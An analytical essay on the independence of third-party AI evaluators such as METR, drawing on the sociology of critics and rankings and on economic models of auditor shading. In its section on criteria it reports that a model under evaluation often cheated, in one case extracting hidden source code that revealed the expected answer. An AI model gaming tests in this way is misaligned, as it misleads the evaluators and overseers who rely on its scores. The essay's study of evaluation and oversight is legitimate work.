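# How independent are third-party AI auditors and evaluators, and who sets their criteria?

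## Who evaluates AI systems, and what independence and criteria mean

In a third-party AI assessment, an outside organisation examines an AI system or the company that builds it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, already test their own products and publish the results in system cards. According to the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outsiders can check those claims and contribute their own methods and expertise. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". But most outside assessors depend on the companies they assess for fees, early access to a model, free computing or future work.

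In June 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI effectively chose the evaluator, because METR needed its consent to use a version with the guardrails off and to read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI does not seem to have paid for the evaluation. METR is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses a large number of free tokens, the units by which developers bill for model use. METR tested the model on its own suite of software tasks, but judged it against a danger threshold that OpenAI had set in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks.

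OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text. METR informally understood that they were checking for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

### Kinds of assessor

Product standards traditionally sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the company examines its own product. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a customer's stake in the product, such as a hospital that tests a diagnostic system before buying it. A third party is neither seller nor buyer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the first-party counterpart to METR's report, places the model below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while METR ruled out only the more severe "Critical"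 level.

First-party evaluation has advantages. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than outside ones at the time, and noted that insiders have better access to relevant material. It also warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

"Third party" has no settled meaning. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, reserve the term for researchers who investigate a company without its knowledge or approval, and call hired firms "external auditors". Most writing on AI uses "third party" for both. In either usage, the term describes an assessor's position outside the company, not how much the assessor depends on it.

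Third parties also do different jobs. An auditor checks a system or company against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's algorithm-auditing consultancy, does this, and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has begun to. An evaluator tests what a system can do or tends to do, with or without a pass mark. METR does this for autonomous software work and SecureBio for biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Benchmark setters build tests that rank or compare many systems. MLCommons produces the AILuminate safety suite, and the start-up Vals AI tests models on legal and financial tasks. Certifiers attest that a product meets a published standard, as UL Solutions and Nemko have traditionally done. Governments also have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center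 for AI Standards and Innovation.

A single assessment can involve several of these. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which AVERI did the grading using the AILuminate test suite, while Singapore's government institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts. Encryption kept the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

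The institutes also shape the criteria that other evaluators use. Their international network has completed its first best-practice guidance, which UK AISI (2026) says should support third-party evaluators. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, authorised the data company Scale AI to assess models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two were to write the criteria jointly.

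METR itself has insisted on the difference between an auditor and an evaluator. By early 2024 it was publicly known as the outside body that safety-tested leading models, and TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* called it the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. In a clarification that year, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The work had been informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a decision to release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version.

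Anyone who took that work for an audit would have overestimated the evaluator's powers. Two years later, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and still warned readers against treating its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "audit" more broadly, for any systematic, evidence-based examination that provides assurance about claims or compliance with standards. It says that frontier AI auditing in its full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, but counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is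 how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That wording is loose enough that a body with no right to publish anything might well satisfy the pledge.

The field of third-party AI evaluation is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It nonetheless secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI grew from eight people to about 30 within the year, while the developers these organisations examine employ thousands.

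### The parts of a criterion

A criterion has four parts: the object tested, the measure, the test conditions, and the threshold that counts as good enough. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the object was a particular version of the model. The measure was the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The conditions included the harness, which is the prompts, tools and software around the model. The threshold came from OpenAI's framework.

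The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. This happened often. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval too wide to be very informative (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

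If a regulator had set a threshold of 48 hours, the same model on the same tasks would have fallen below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two, without anyone falsifying anything. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it based its conclusion about self-improvement partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

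Thresholds are just as sensitive to wording. OpenAI sets out two alternative tests for "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under the first, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many", and whether a single hint from an expert counts as intervention. Because the developer wrote the test, even an outside evaluator who applies it honestly is applying the developer's idea of what is dangerous.

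### Independence and what threatens it

An evaluator is independent in fact when its ties to the company do not sway its judgement. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that they do. Accountants draw this distinction because no one can inspect an auditor's state of mind, and auditors may not notice their own bias. Rules therefore mostly regulate ties, which are visible. These rules are imprecise because an evaluator with ties to the company may still report honestly, while one with no financial ties may be influenced by the hope of a job there.

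The accountants' international code of ethics names five threats to independence, and AI offers an example, or at least a plausible candidate, for each.

Self-interest is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. Vals AI charges developers to test their models, and Inc. Russia reports that its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to sit the SAT. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the College Board has so many customers that it can risk losing any one of them, whereas there are few frontier developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors worry "Is my business going to dry up?" after giving an unfavourable report.

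Self-review arises when assessors judge their own earlier work. Scale AI mainly sells training data, so as an official evaluator it could grade models trained on data it sold, though FedScoop does not report that this happened. METR has a milder version of the problem. It prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. METR's evaluations now sometimes apply the thresholds in such policies.

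An advocacy threat arises when an assessor also promotes its client. When Anthropic brought in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026, Accenture already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict.

Familiarity between evaluators and AI company staff is hard to avoid in such a small field. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. But familiarity doesn't necessarily make evaluators lenient. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI and described herself to TIME as one of its most openly critical employees.

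Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure on the assessor. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying whether its advertising system amplified political misinformation. According to Farley and Lansang, the company said the researchers had broken its terms of service by scraping data. Pressure can also reach an evaluator's sources. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they violated its rules on sensitive information.

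### Bent findings and bent criteria

Pressure can distort an evaluator's findings or the criteria behind them. An evaluator may run a sound test and then soften, delay or omit what it learned, or it may report faithfully on a test that was too easy, too narrow or too short to find problems. Farley and Lansang see both dangers in hired auditors, who may feel pressure to publish "narrow and positive findings" and who, without mandatory standards, can change the standards they apply.

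Biased criteria are harder to detect than biased findings. Repeating a test exposes a biased finding because the results will not match the report, but if the criteria were biased, the repeat will only confirm the original result. An outsider can detect biased criteria only by knowing which other tests were possible, which is why NTIA treats disclosure of scope and method as critical to an audit's credibility.

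Evaluators seldom describe such pressure on their own work, but METR does in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four developers. METR wrote that the need for good working relationships affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The omissions marginally affected the findings, while avoiding comparisons changed the criterion by excluding a question that many readers would want answered. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that the main ones would have differed without this pressure.

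Evaluators that depend on a company can still criticize it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) relied on material that Anthropic had chosen to share, but it found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Who should write the criteria is disputed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating approaches that companies have preselected. This would stop companies from choosing how they are tested, but it would also give a paid auditor more freedom to choose a lenient test. A shared standard limits that freedom, provided someone disinterested writes it. The Appia Foundation, which publishes specifications for judging AI systems, counts Google and Microsoft among its founding members, alongside the testing firm Nemko, according to Nemko Digital. Expertise is a good reason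 to include Google and Microsoft, but the specifications may one day cover their products.

Some of the pressure is commercial and comes from fees, access and investors' expectations. Access can matter even where no fee is involved. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra, narrowed its assessment, and then got only four. According to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's timetable changed the conditions of the test, although no one asked for a more favorable result. Commercial pressure can also prevent an audit from starting. Lawyers tell O'Neil that clients would rather not learn of a problem they cannot fix, which she calls the most common reason she does not get a job.

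Professional pressure comes from careers, peers and the wish to be seen as expert. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point to assessors who later take jobs at companies they once judged. The influence of peers can be harder to predict. An evaluator whose standing depends on safety researchers may gain from an alarming result, and a benchmark setter may gain from a test that other specialists admire for its difficulty, whether or not it measures anything users need. Removing financial ties would not remove this pressure. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that competent evaluators need expertise, which will probably mean that "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess.

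## Theory from cultural fields: how critics, rankers and gatekeepers change their standards

Careers and reputations also shape the judgement of people who rate concerts, restaurants and universities, and sociologists have studied these people for half a century. Newspaper critics, restaurant guides and sales charts are all intermediaries between producers and a public that uses them to judge what is good. Researchers have dated several changes in the standards of these intermediaries, and in most cases nobody was paying for a favourable verdict. The cases therefore help explain how criteria can change while the people who apply them remain honest.

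### Two audiences, two standards

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called art and literature "fields", in which producers, critics, dealers, publishers, academies and schools compete over who deserves a reputation and who has the right to grant one. In *The Market of Symbolic Goods*, Bourdieu (1985) divided the field by audience. At one end is restricted production, where poets and avant-garde painters work mainly for other poets and painters, who are also their competitors. At the other end is large-scale production, where publishers and theatre managers try to reach as many buyers as they can.

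Bourdieu (1996), in *The Rules of Art*, argued that people at the two ends of a cultural field measure success differently. Under the "heteronomous" principle, outsiders decide who matters through print runs, ticket sales and official honours, while under the "autonomous" principle only the esteem of peers counts. At the autonomous end, popularity can even damage a writer's standing. Bourdieu thought such writers had an interest in appearing disinterested, since the esteem they earn by refusing money sometimes brings them money later.

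Bourdieu defined a field's autonomy as its power to set its own criteria for making and judging work, so autonomy in this theory has more to do with who sets the criteria than with income. He proposed observing it by comparing two rankings of a period's writers, one by their success with the public and one by the respect of other writers. The more the rankings differ, the more autonomous the field. Another sign of autonomy is how harshly members punish colleagues who take orders from outside.

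Artists did not win this power permanently. In the seventeenth century, the French royal academy of painting, under Charles Le Brun, trained painters, judged them and gave them work. It controlled the teaching of drawing and held the exclusive right to carry out painting and sculpture for the state. An anonymous market later freed artists from such patrons, but publishers and dealers then confronted them with sales figures. An evaluator that replaces one large funder with many customers could similarly face pressure from a new source.

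Independence from the public also had a drawback. French writers turned away from the buying public after 1830, and critics increasingly stopped judging work and instead explained what artists had meant. Bourdieu called the resulting circles "mutual admiration societies". Their critics depended little on the market but were hardly independent of the artists they wrote about.

Bourdieu's account of Parisian theatre critics bears most directly on whether an evaluator is independent in fact. Commercial "boulevard" theatres in Paris offered safe entertainment to an older, wealthier audience, while experimental theatres charged less and drew students and teachers. Jean-Jacques Gautier, for many years a critic at the conservative daily *Le Figaro*, wrote warmly of boulevard theatre. Critics like him insisted that they never adopted their readers' opinions, and Bourdieu believed them. Gautier's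 explanation was that a good editor, himself selected by the paper in much the same way, picks a critic who naturally speaks the paper's language.

A critic chosen this way doesn't need to be pressured. Economists who model paid evaluation usually assume that the evaluator gains something by slanting the report, but Gautier only had to write what he thought. A rule against interfering with his reviews would have changed nothing, because the decision that mattered was the choice of critic, made before he wrote anything.

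Bourdieu supported the argument with reviews, interviews and the social make-up of theatre audiences. These are good evidence that critics' views matched their readers', but they can't show whether editors hired critics for those views or critics drifted towards their readers after years in the job. If critics moved to a paper with quite different readers and kept both their verdicts and their influence, that would be strong evidence against his explanation.

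### Conformity and institutional logics

Bourdieu mostly explained why judges differ, while DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. The title refers to the sociologist Max Weber's fear that efficient bureaucracy would become an iron cage nobody could escape. Weber saw market competition as a main force behind bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since taken over that role.

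DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organisations more alike. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from any organisation that others depend on for resources. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who cannot tell which method works copy an organisation that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and job markets and carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next. They expected organisations to converge most where a few suppliers control the resources, where goals are ambiguous and methods poorly understood, and where professional networks are dense.

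Similarity does not imply leniency, because a field could just as well converge on a strict standard. It is also weak evidence of imitation, since ten organisations may adopt the same method simply because it works. Distinguishing imitation from learning would require looking at what happens when the method fails. Organisations that drop it as soon as evidence shows that it doesn't work were probably learning, while those that keep it until a prestigious competitor drops it were probably copying.

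A related body of theory concerns what people in a field take for granted. It began with a 1991 essay by Roger Friedland and Robert Alford, who objected to explaining behaviour by interests and power alone, because institutions such as the market, the state, the family and religion each give people a different idea of what is worth pursuing. An institutional logic is one such set of beliefs and practices, including beliefs about what counts as good work and who has the authority to judge it. For example, a professional logic judges an orchestra by the skill and understanding of its playing, while a market logic judges it by how many seats it fills.

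Logics guide what people do, but new practices can also change the logics, according to *Dynamics of Organizational Practices and Identities* (Thornton 2012), a chapter of the book Thornton wrote with William Ocasio and Michael Lounsbury. A critic who starts to mention attendance because an editor asked may, after some years, come to regard attendance as part of the orchestra's quality.

In the best-known test of the idea, *Institutional Logics and the Historical Contingency of Power in Organizations*, Thornton and Ocasio (1999) studied American publishers of college books between 1958 and 1990. From interviews and historical records, they concluded that the industry had moved from an editorial logic to a market logic in the mid-1970s. They then used event history models to estimate how various conditions raised or lowered the chance that a company would replace its chief executive in a given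 period.

Different conditions predicted when companies replaced their heads in the two periods. In the editorial period, executives concentrated on relationships between authors and editors and on growth from within, and the timing of succession depended on a company's size and structure. In the market period, they concentrated on competition for resources and on buying other companies, and succession depended on the state of the product market and on takeovers. If the same conditions had predicted succession in both periods, the claim that the logic changed would have failed.

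The study provides stronger evidence about when the change happened than about what caused it. Ownership changed along with beliefs, and a conglomerate that has just bought a publisher can replace its head regardless of what people in the industry believe about good books. Thornton and Ocasio also did not measure the books themselves, so the study is evidence about what executives attended to and leaves open whether editors accepted worse manuscripts. In *Institutional Logics*, Thornton and Ocasio (2008) reviewed applications of the approach to savings banks, hospitals, colleges and mutual funds, among others. They focused on mechanisms and deliberately did not assess how strong each study's findings were, so the number of applications should not count as confirmation.

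### Orchestra critics and restaurant guides

The closest study of evaluators concerns the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, whose musicians went on strike in 1996. In *From the Critics' Corner*, Glynn and Lounsbury (2005) compared critics' reviews from before and after the strike. The orchestra's resources had been declining, and Glynn and Lounsbury argue that its traditional aesthetic logic gave way to a more commercial one. The strike made the mixture of the two logics visible.

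Glynn and Lounsbury call this "blending". On their account, critics kept their aesthetic standards and added market considerations. This kind of change is harder to spot than a replacement because much of the old vocabulary survives. Someone reading two reviews written several years apart could see that both discussed interpretation and technique, and miss that the critic now also gave weight to whether a programme would draw a crowd.

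Comparing texts is a good way to detect what critics write about, but a weaker way to establish whether they would have judged the same performance differently, since no orchestra plays the same concert before and after a strike. The comparison also needs a control. If critics in cities whose orchestras had no strike or money trouble began writing about audiences at the same time, the cause would lie in newspapers or classical music generally, and Atlanta's crisis would explain little. And if critics wrote more about ticket sales but kept praising and faulting the same things, the blending would have changed their subject matter but not their standard.

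The record for French gastronomy is longer. Classical cuisine was based on an inherited repertoire of dishes and heavy sauces. Its rival, nouvelle cuisine, favoured fresh ingredients, short cooking times and the chef's own invention. Critics helped create this new standard. In 1973 Henri Gault and Christian Millau, who published a restaurant guide, set out its principles in a list of ten commandments.

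In 2003, Hayagreeva Rao, Philippe Monin and Rodolphe Durand published a study of how elite chefs moved from classical to nouvelle cuisine between 1970 and 1997. Chefs were more likely to abandon classical cuisine when others had already done so and had gained by it. They were also more likely to switch when the movement's activists had higher standing and when more had been written about what the new kind of chef was supposed to be. The finding fits mimetic pressure well, because a chef in 1975 could not reliably know which style would last but could see how other chefs were doing.

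*Border Crossing* (Durand, Rao and Monin, 2005) examined how critics responded to chefs who borrowed from the rival cuisine, such as a classical chef who adopted a nouvelle technique. Critics gave these chefs lower ratings, but the penalty shrank as more of their peers borrowed too. The chefs changed the boundary between the two cuisines, and critics eventually recognised the new one.

So a guide's standard in this field partly depended on how many of the chefs it judged were breaking it, without any chef having to pay or threaten anyone. This may have been reasonable, because a critic who might take one chef's odd combination for a mistake has more reason to reconsider when thirty chefs serve one. The cooking might also have improved with practice, which would raise ratings without any change of standard. The cleanest test would be a chef whose borrowed dishes stayed the same for years while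 other chefs began borrowing too. If that chef's ratings did not recover, the shrinking penalty would have to come from better cooking.

The French evidence documents copying among chefs, though it is often read as showing imitation throughout the field. Support for the idea that one guide copied another's criteria comes mainly from DiMaggio and Powell's general theory.

*Code and conduct in French cuisine* (Durand, Rao and Monin, 2007) distinguishes menu changes that keep to the code of a restaurant's cuisine from changes that violate it. An evaluator's changes fall into similar kinds. Replacing worn-out questions with new ones of the same type preserves the code, whereas deciding that speed now matters as much as accuracy violates it. People who see only the final rating may have trouble telling which kind of change the evaluator has made.

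### When the count changes

Until May 1991, the American trade magazine *Billboard* compiled its album chart from reports by record shops, whose staff ranked what was selling. Staff could misjudge their shop's sales, and record companies had a strong incentive to win their favour. *Billboard* then switched to SoundScan, which counted barcode scans at the till. Country music rose sharply on the chart, and in September Garth Brooks's *Ropin' the Wind* became the first country album to enter it at number one.

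N. Anand and Richard Peterson (2000) used the episode to argue that people in a business understand their market through whatever regular information they all watch, which for the record industry was the chart. When the counting method changed, executives saw a different market and revised their ideas about which music was worth backing. Buyers had not changed their taste in a week, and nobody had argued that country music was better than executives had thought.

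The new count was more accurate and removed an obvious opportunity for influence, but it still reflected choices about what to count. It measured purchases, so an album that a million people bought and played once ranked above one that half a million people bought and loved. At first it also missed many small shops that had no scanners. The rival explanation for what followed is that country music was already growing before 1991. If record companies had been increasing their investment in country at the same rate before the switch as after it, the chart would have recorded a change that was already under way.

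Law schools went further than record companies, because they could change the numbers used to judge them. *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. In the period that Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) studied, 40% of a school's score came from surveys of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. The rest came from its admissions selectivity, graduate employment and resources. Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators and professors, and found that schools had reorganised much of their work around this formula.

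Administrators broke the rank down into its components and worked on the ones they could control. Schools set targets for the median admission test score and moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, where the magazine did not then count their scores. Some briefly hired their own unemployed graduates so that they counted as employed. Schools also spent heavily on brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey.

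Espeland and Sauder called this "reactivity", meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. They identified two processes behind it. The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Few professors know much about 180 law schools, so those who answer the survey may fall back on last year's ranking, and if applicants avoid a school because its rank has slipped, its scores fall the following year. The second is commensuration, which means measuring different qualities on a single scale. A school that trains lawyers for poor rural counties and one that trains corporate lawyers each get a number on that scale, and whatever the scale omits becomes harder to defend in a budget meeting.

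The magazine did not need to depend on the law schools to have these effects. Even a fully independent evaluator can distort a field if its measure is narrow and its audience is large. Disclosing fees and banning gifts would therefore not have reversed the change in scholarships.

Interviews leave some doubt about how much the ranking caused, since deans can blame an unpopular decision on *U.S. News*. The evidence against the mechanism would be stronger if similar schools outside any ranking had changed their admissions in the same way, or if the ranked schools had improved just as much on things the magazine ignored. In 2006, Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank, and argued that this competition weakened the influence of any one list. But a school with several lists to choose from can advertise whichever one ranks it highest, a practice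 known elsewhere as shopping.

### The audit as a ritual of comfort

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power based a broad argument about evaluation on Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s, when formal audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management. Demand for audits grew much faster than evidence that they worked.

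In Power's explanation, an auditor who visits a hospital for a week cannot observe the quality of its medicine, so the auditor examines the hospital's system for monitoring quality, such as whether there is a procedure, whether somebody signed the form and whether a committee met. The audit becomes a check on the organisation's own checks. Managers learn what auditors look for and produce the records that make their organisation auditable, and the audit confirms that the records exist. A clean report reassures outsiders, although nobody has looked closely at what worried them.

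An audit can lead to what Power called decoupling, where the organisation sets up an office to satisfy the auditors and otherwise carries on as before. It can also lead to colonisation, where the audit changes the work itself, and doctors or teachers start to do what they can document. Law schools did something very similar when they rearranged their scholarships. When an audited organisation collapses, people usually blame that particular audit and ask for a stricter one, so almost no failure weakens the general belief in auditing.

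That last point is also the weakest part of the argument. If a clean audit before a scandal and a tougher one afterwards both count as evidence of ritual, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Accounting scholars also objected that Power used "audit" too broadly. Financial audits, inspections and performance targets work differently, and much of the damage he described may come from targets, which a government can impose without auditors.

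Both objections are reasonable. The argument is more useful for examining a particular audit than for describing a whole society. An audit is more than a ritual if its auditors sometimes reach conclusions the organisation dislikes and somebody acts differently as a result. If neither happens over many audits of organisations with known problems, Power's description probably fits.

### How far this carries over to AI

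None of these sociologists was writing about AI evaluation, so we can only apply their work to it by inference. The most obvious difference is that some AI tests have checkable answers. Whether a program runs or crashes doesn't depend on anyone's institutional logic. A symphony review has no comparable check, so in Atlanta it was hard to separate the critic's standard from the critic's verdict.

In AI evaluation, setting a standard is easier to separate from applying it. People still have to choose which programs to ask the model to write, how long to let it work and what result is good enough. They must also decide how to score cheating, which made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cultural mechanisms also operate here, we would expect them to affect the choice of tests, conditions and thresholds, while individual scores remain reproducible. Some assessments have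 no answer key. Judging whether a developer's argument about risk is adequate is much more like reviewing a concert, so the verdict itself could drift.

Bourdieu's two poles only partly fit AI evaluation. METR, which answers mainly to the opinion of safety researchers, looks like restricted production, while Vals AI, which has paying customers, looks more commercial. But a nineteenth-century poet's peers were mostly separate from the book-buying public, whereas frontier AI companies employ many of the specialists whose respect their evaluators want. An evaluator that refuses money from the companies it tests may therefore still depend on their employees for its reputation.

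His account of Gautier seems to apply more easily to AI evaluation. A developer that can choose its evaluator need not press for a favourable report if it can find a competent organisation that already considers its approach sensible. Every statement of independence that evaluator signed could be true. One way to check whether this selection matters would be to have someone other than the developer assign evaluators at random. If the randomly assigned evaluators chose tests as demanding as those used by evaluators the developers had picked, and reached similar conclusions, selection would not be doing much harm.

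Blended standards would appear when an evaluator's resources change. Vals AI tests models on legal and financial tasks for buyers who need to know whether a model can do that work, which is a legitimate criterion. The worry is that evaluators will leave out other information as paying customers come to matter more. METR's reluctance to invite comparisons between developers was a loss of this kind. A proper study of this mechanism would compare how evaluators' tests changed after they began taking developers' fees with how tests changed at evaluators whose funding stayed the same. If both groups' tests changed alike, the fees would not explain the change.

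Nearly all the conditions under which DiMaggio and Powell expected convergence are present in AI evaluation. A handful of developers control access to the models, no one has settled how to measure dangerous capabilities, and the specialists form a small professional circle. Developers' adoption of METR's idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities could be an example of convergence, though they may have adopted it on its merits. When METR's time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol proved erratic, METR was willing to look beyond that measure, which is some evidence that it isn't blindly attached to a familiar method.

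Developers can probably adapt to a measure faster than law schools did, because they can train a model on tasks that resemble a popular test within weeks, while a law school needs a year to admit a new class. There is also some evidence that benchmarks have narrowed AI research. But training towards a test isn't always gaming. If the model also improves on new tasks that nobody could have prepared for, the training has built a real skill, which would count against the pessimistic reading.

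Changes in how AI models are measured deserve the same suspicion as changes in how *Billboard* counted. Suppose buyers switched from comparing models by the share of tasks completed to comparing them by the hours of human checking each one required. The ranking might change overnight even though the models had not, and developers would start working on whatever would improve their rank. If their research priorities did not change after several such switches, the measure would have less influence on AI development than the charts had on music.

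Power's suspicion is hardest to dismiss where a pledge requires only that an outside auditor be involved. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report goes further than a ritual of comfort would. By Power's standard, though, an audit needs more than an unwelcome conclusion. The developer must also delay a release, restrict a model or redo its analysis because of what the outsider found.

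## Economic models: when a paid evaluator shades its report

Sociologists of culture mostly study judges who believe their own verdicts, while economists usually start with an evaluator who knows what it found and has to decide whether to report it. An evaluator shades its report when it makes the report more favourable than the evidence warrants. Economists' models of human motives are crude, but they show which quantities would have to change for an evaluator to behave differently.

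### Keeping a client and keeping a reputation

The standard account comes from *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. She assumed that auditors learn a client's books in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper to perform. Audit firms competing for a new client therefore bid below cost, a practice called low-balling, and recover the loss through profits in later years. Those profits last only as long as the client stays, so a client who threatens to leave has some power over the auditor.

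*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) identified an incentive against shading reports. An auditor caught covering for one client could lose the others, so the future fees it expects from them act as a bond against cheating. The bond grows with the number of clients, and DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should be more independent. She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounts and report it. The bond mainly affects whether an auditor reports a breach it has discovered.

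A simplified version of her argument needs four quantities. Let q be the chance that an honest report loses the client, and V the present value of keeping that client. Let d be the chance that someone exposes a shaded report, and L the loss if that happens. Honesty then costs q × V on average and shading costs d × L, so an evaluator that cares only about money will shade when

q × V > d × L

Suppose a client brings in a profit of $0.3 million a year for five years. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of that profit, V, is about $1.3 million. If an honest, unfavourable report would lose the client 40% of the time, its expected cost to the evaluator is $0.52 million. If outsiders would expose one shaded report in 20, and exposure would cost the evaluator $8 million, the expected cost of shading is $0.40 million, so shading is more profitable. Doubling the chance of exposure raises that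 cost to $0.80 million and makes honesty more profitable. The break-even chance of exposure is 6.5%, and an evaluator could not estimate its own risk precisely enough to know whether it was above or below that.

The number of clients matters as much as DeAngelo thought. If all clients are worth the same and exposure would drive away every other client, honesty is more profitable only when the evaluator has more than q/d other clients, which is eight in this example. A large accounting firm has far more than eight, but an evaluator that specialises in frontier models may not have that many, because so few companies build them. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the spread of fee income across clients as the key private incentive for good auditing, an incentive this market can hardly provide. Taking on banks or hospitals as clients would help only if they would leave after learning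 that the evaluator had shaded a report for an AI company.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, doubted much of this. Nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall significantly with experience of a client, and a study of Australian audit fees had found no low-balling. Even if low-balling occurs, the bond weakens as auditors recover their initial discounts, and auditors and clients typically stayed together for about 20 years. They also called it extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating would lose all its other clients. If only half of them left, the evaluator in the example would need more than 16 other clients.

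Simunic and Stein's most serious objection was that an auditor who hides a known material error commits fraud. The prospect of prison or a lost licence probably outweighs any fee, so large and small firms should be equally unlikely to lie. This argument is persuasive for accountants but much less so for AI evaluators, most of whom have no licence to lose. Simunic and Stein also accepted that a reporting problem may arise where the criteria for an error are ambiguous, as they often are in AI evaluation.

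An evaluator under pressure can use that ambiguity without hiding anything, by choosing a shorter test or interpreting a vague threshold generously. Repeating the test would only confirm the result, so the chance of exposure is very low. At d = 1%, shading in the example costs only $0.08 million on average. If the model is right, commercial pressure should therefore distort criteria more than findings.

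The model also treats shading as a deliberate choice, so it doesn't cover evaluators like the theatre critic Gautier, whose honest opinions already suited the newspaper that hired him.

### Access as payment

Refusing fees does not remove the incentive to shade a report, because V can consist of anything the evaluator would not want to lose. Suppose a nonprofit takes no money from developers, but early access to one developer's unreleased models helps it raise an extra $0.5 million a year in grants. Over five years, that access is worth about $2.2 million. Even if an unfavourable report would end the access only a quarter of the time, reporting honestly would cost the nonprofit $0.54 million on average. With the same risk of exposure as before, the nonprofit would still gain by shading its report.

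Access may create a stronger dependence than fees do. An evaluator that loses one client's fees can replace them with another's, but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. A developer can also limit access without ending it, by offering fewer days or an earlier version of the model. The evaluator may then be unable to tell whether the developer is retaliating or has a tight schedule.

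Refusing fees can still help by increasing what the evaluator would lose if exposed. Donors who support an evaluator because it is independent would probably leave if they learned it had shaded a report, while some developers might not mind. The nonprofit does better by reporting honestly if exposure would cost it more than about $10.8 million. METR has about $71 million in recent commitments, so it may well have more than that at stake. An enforceable right of access would instead make it harder for the developer to punish an honest report.

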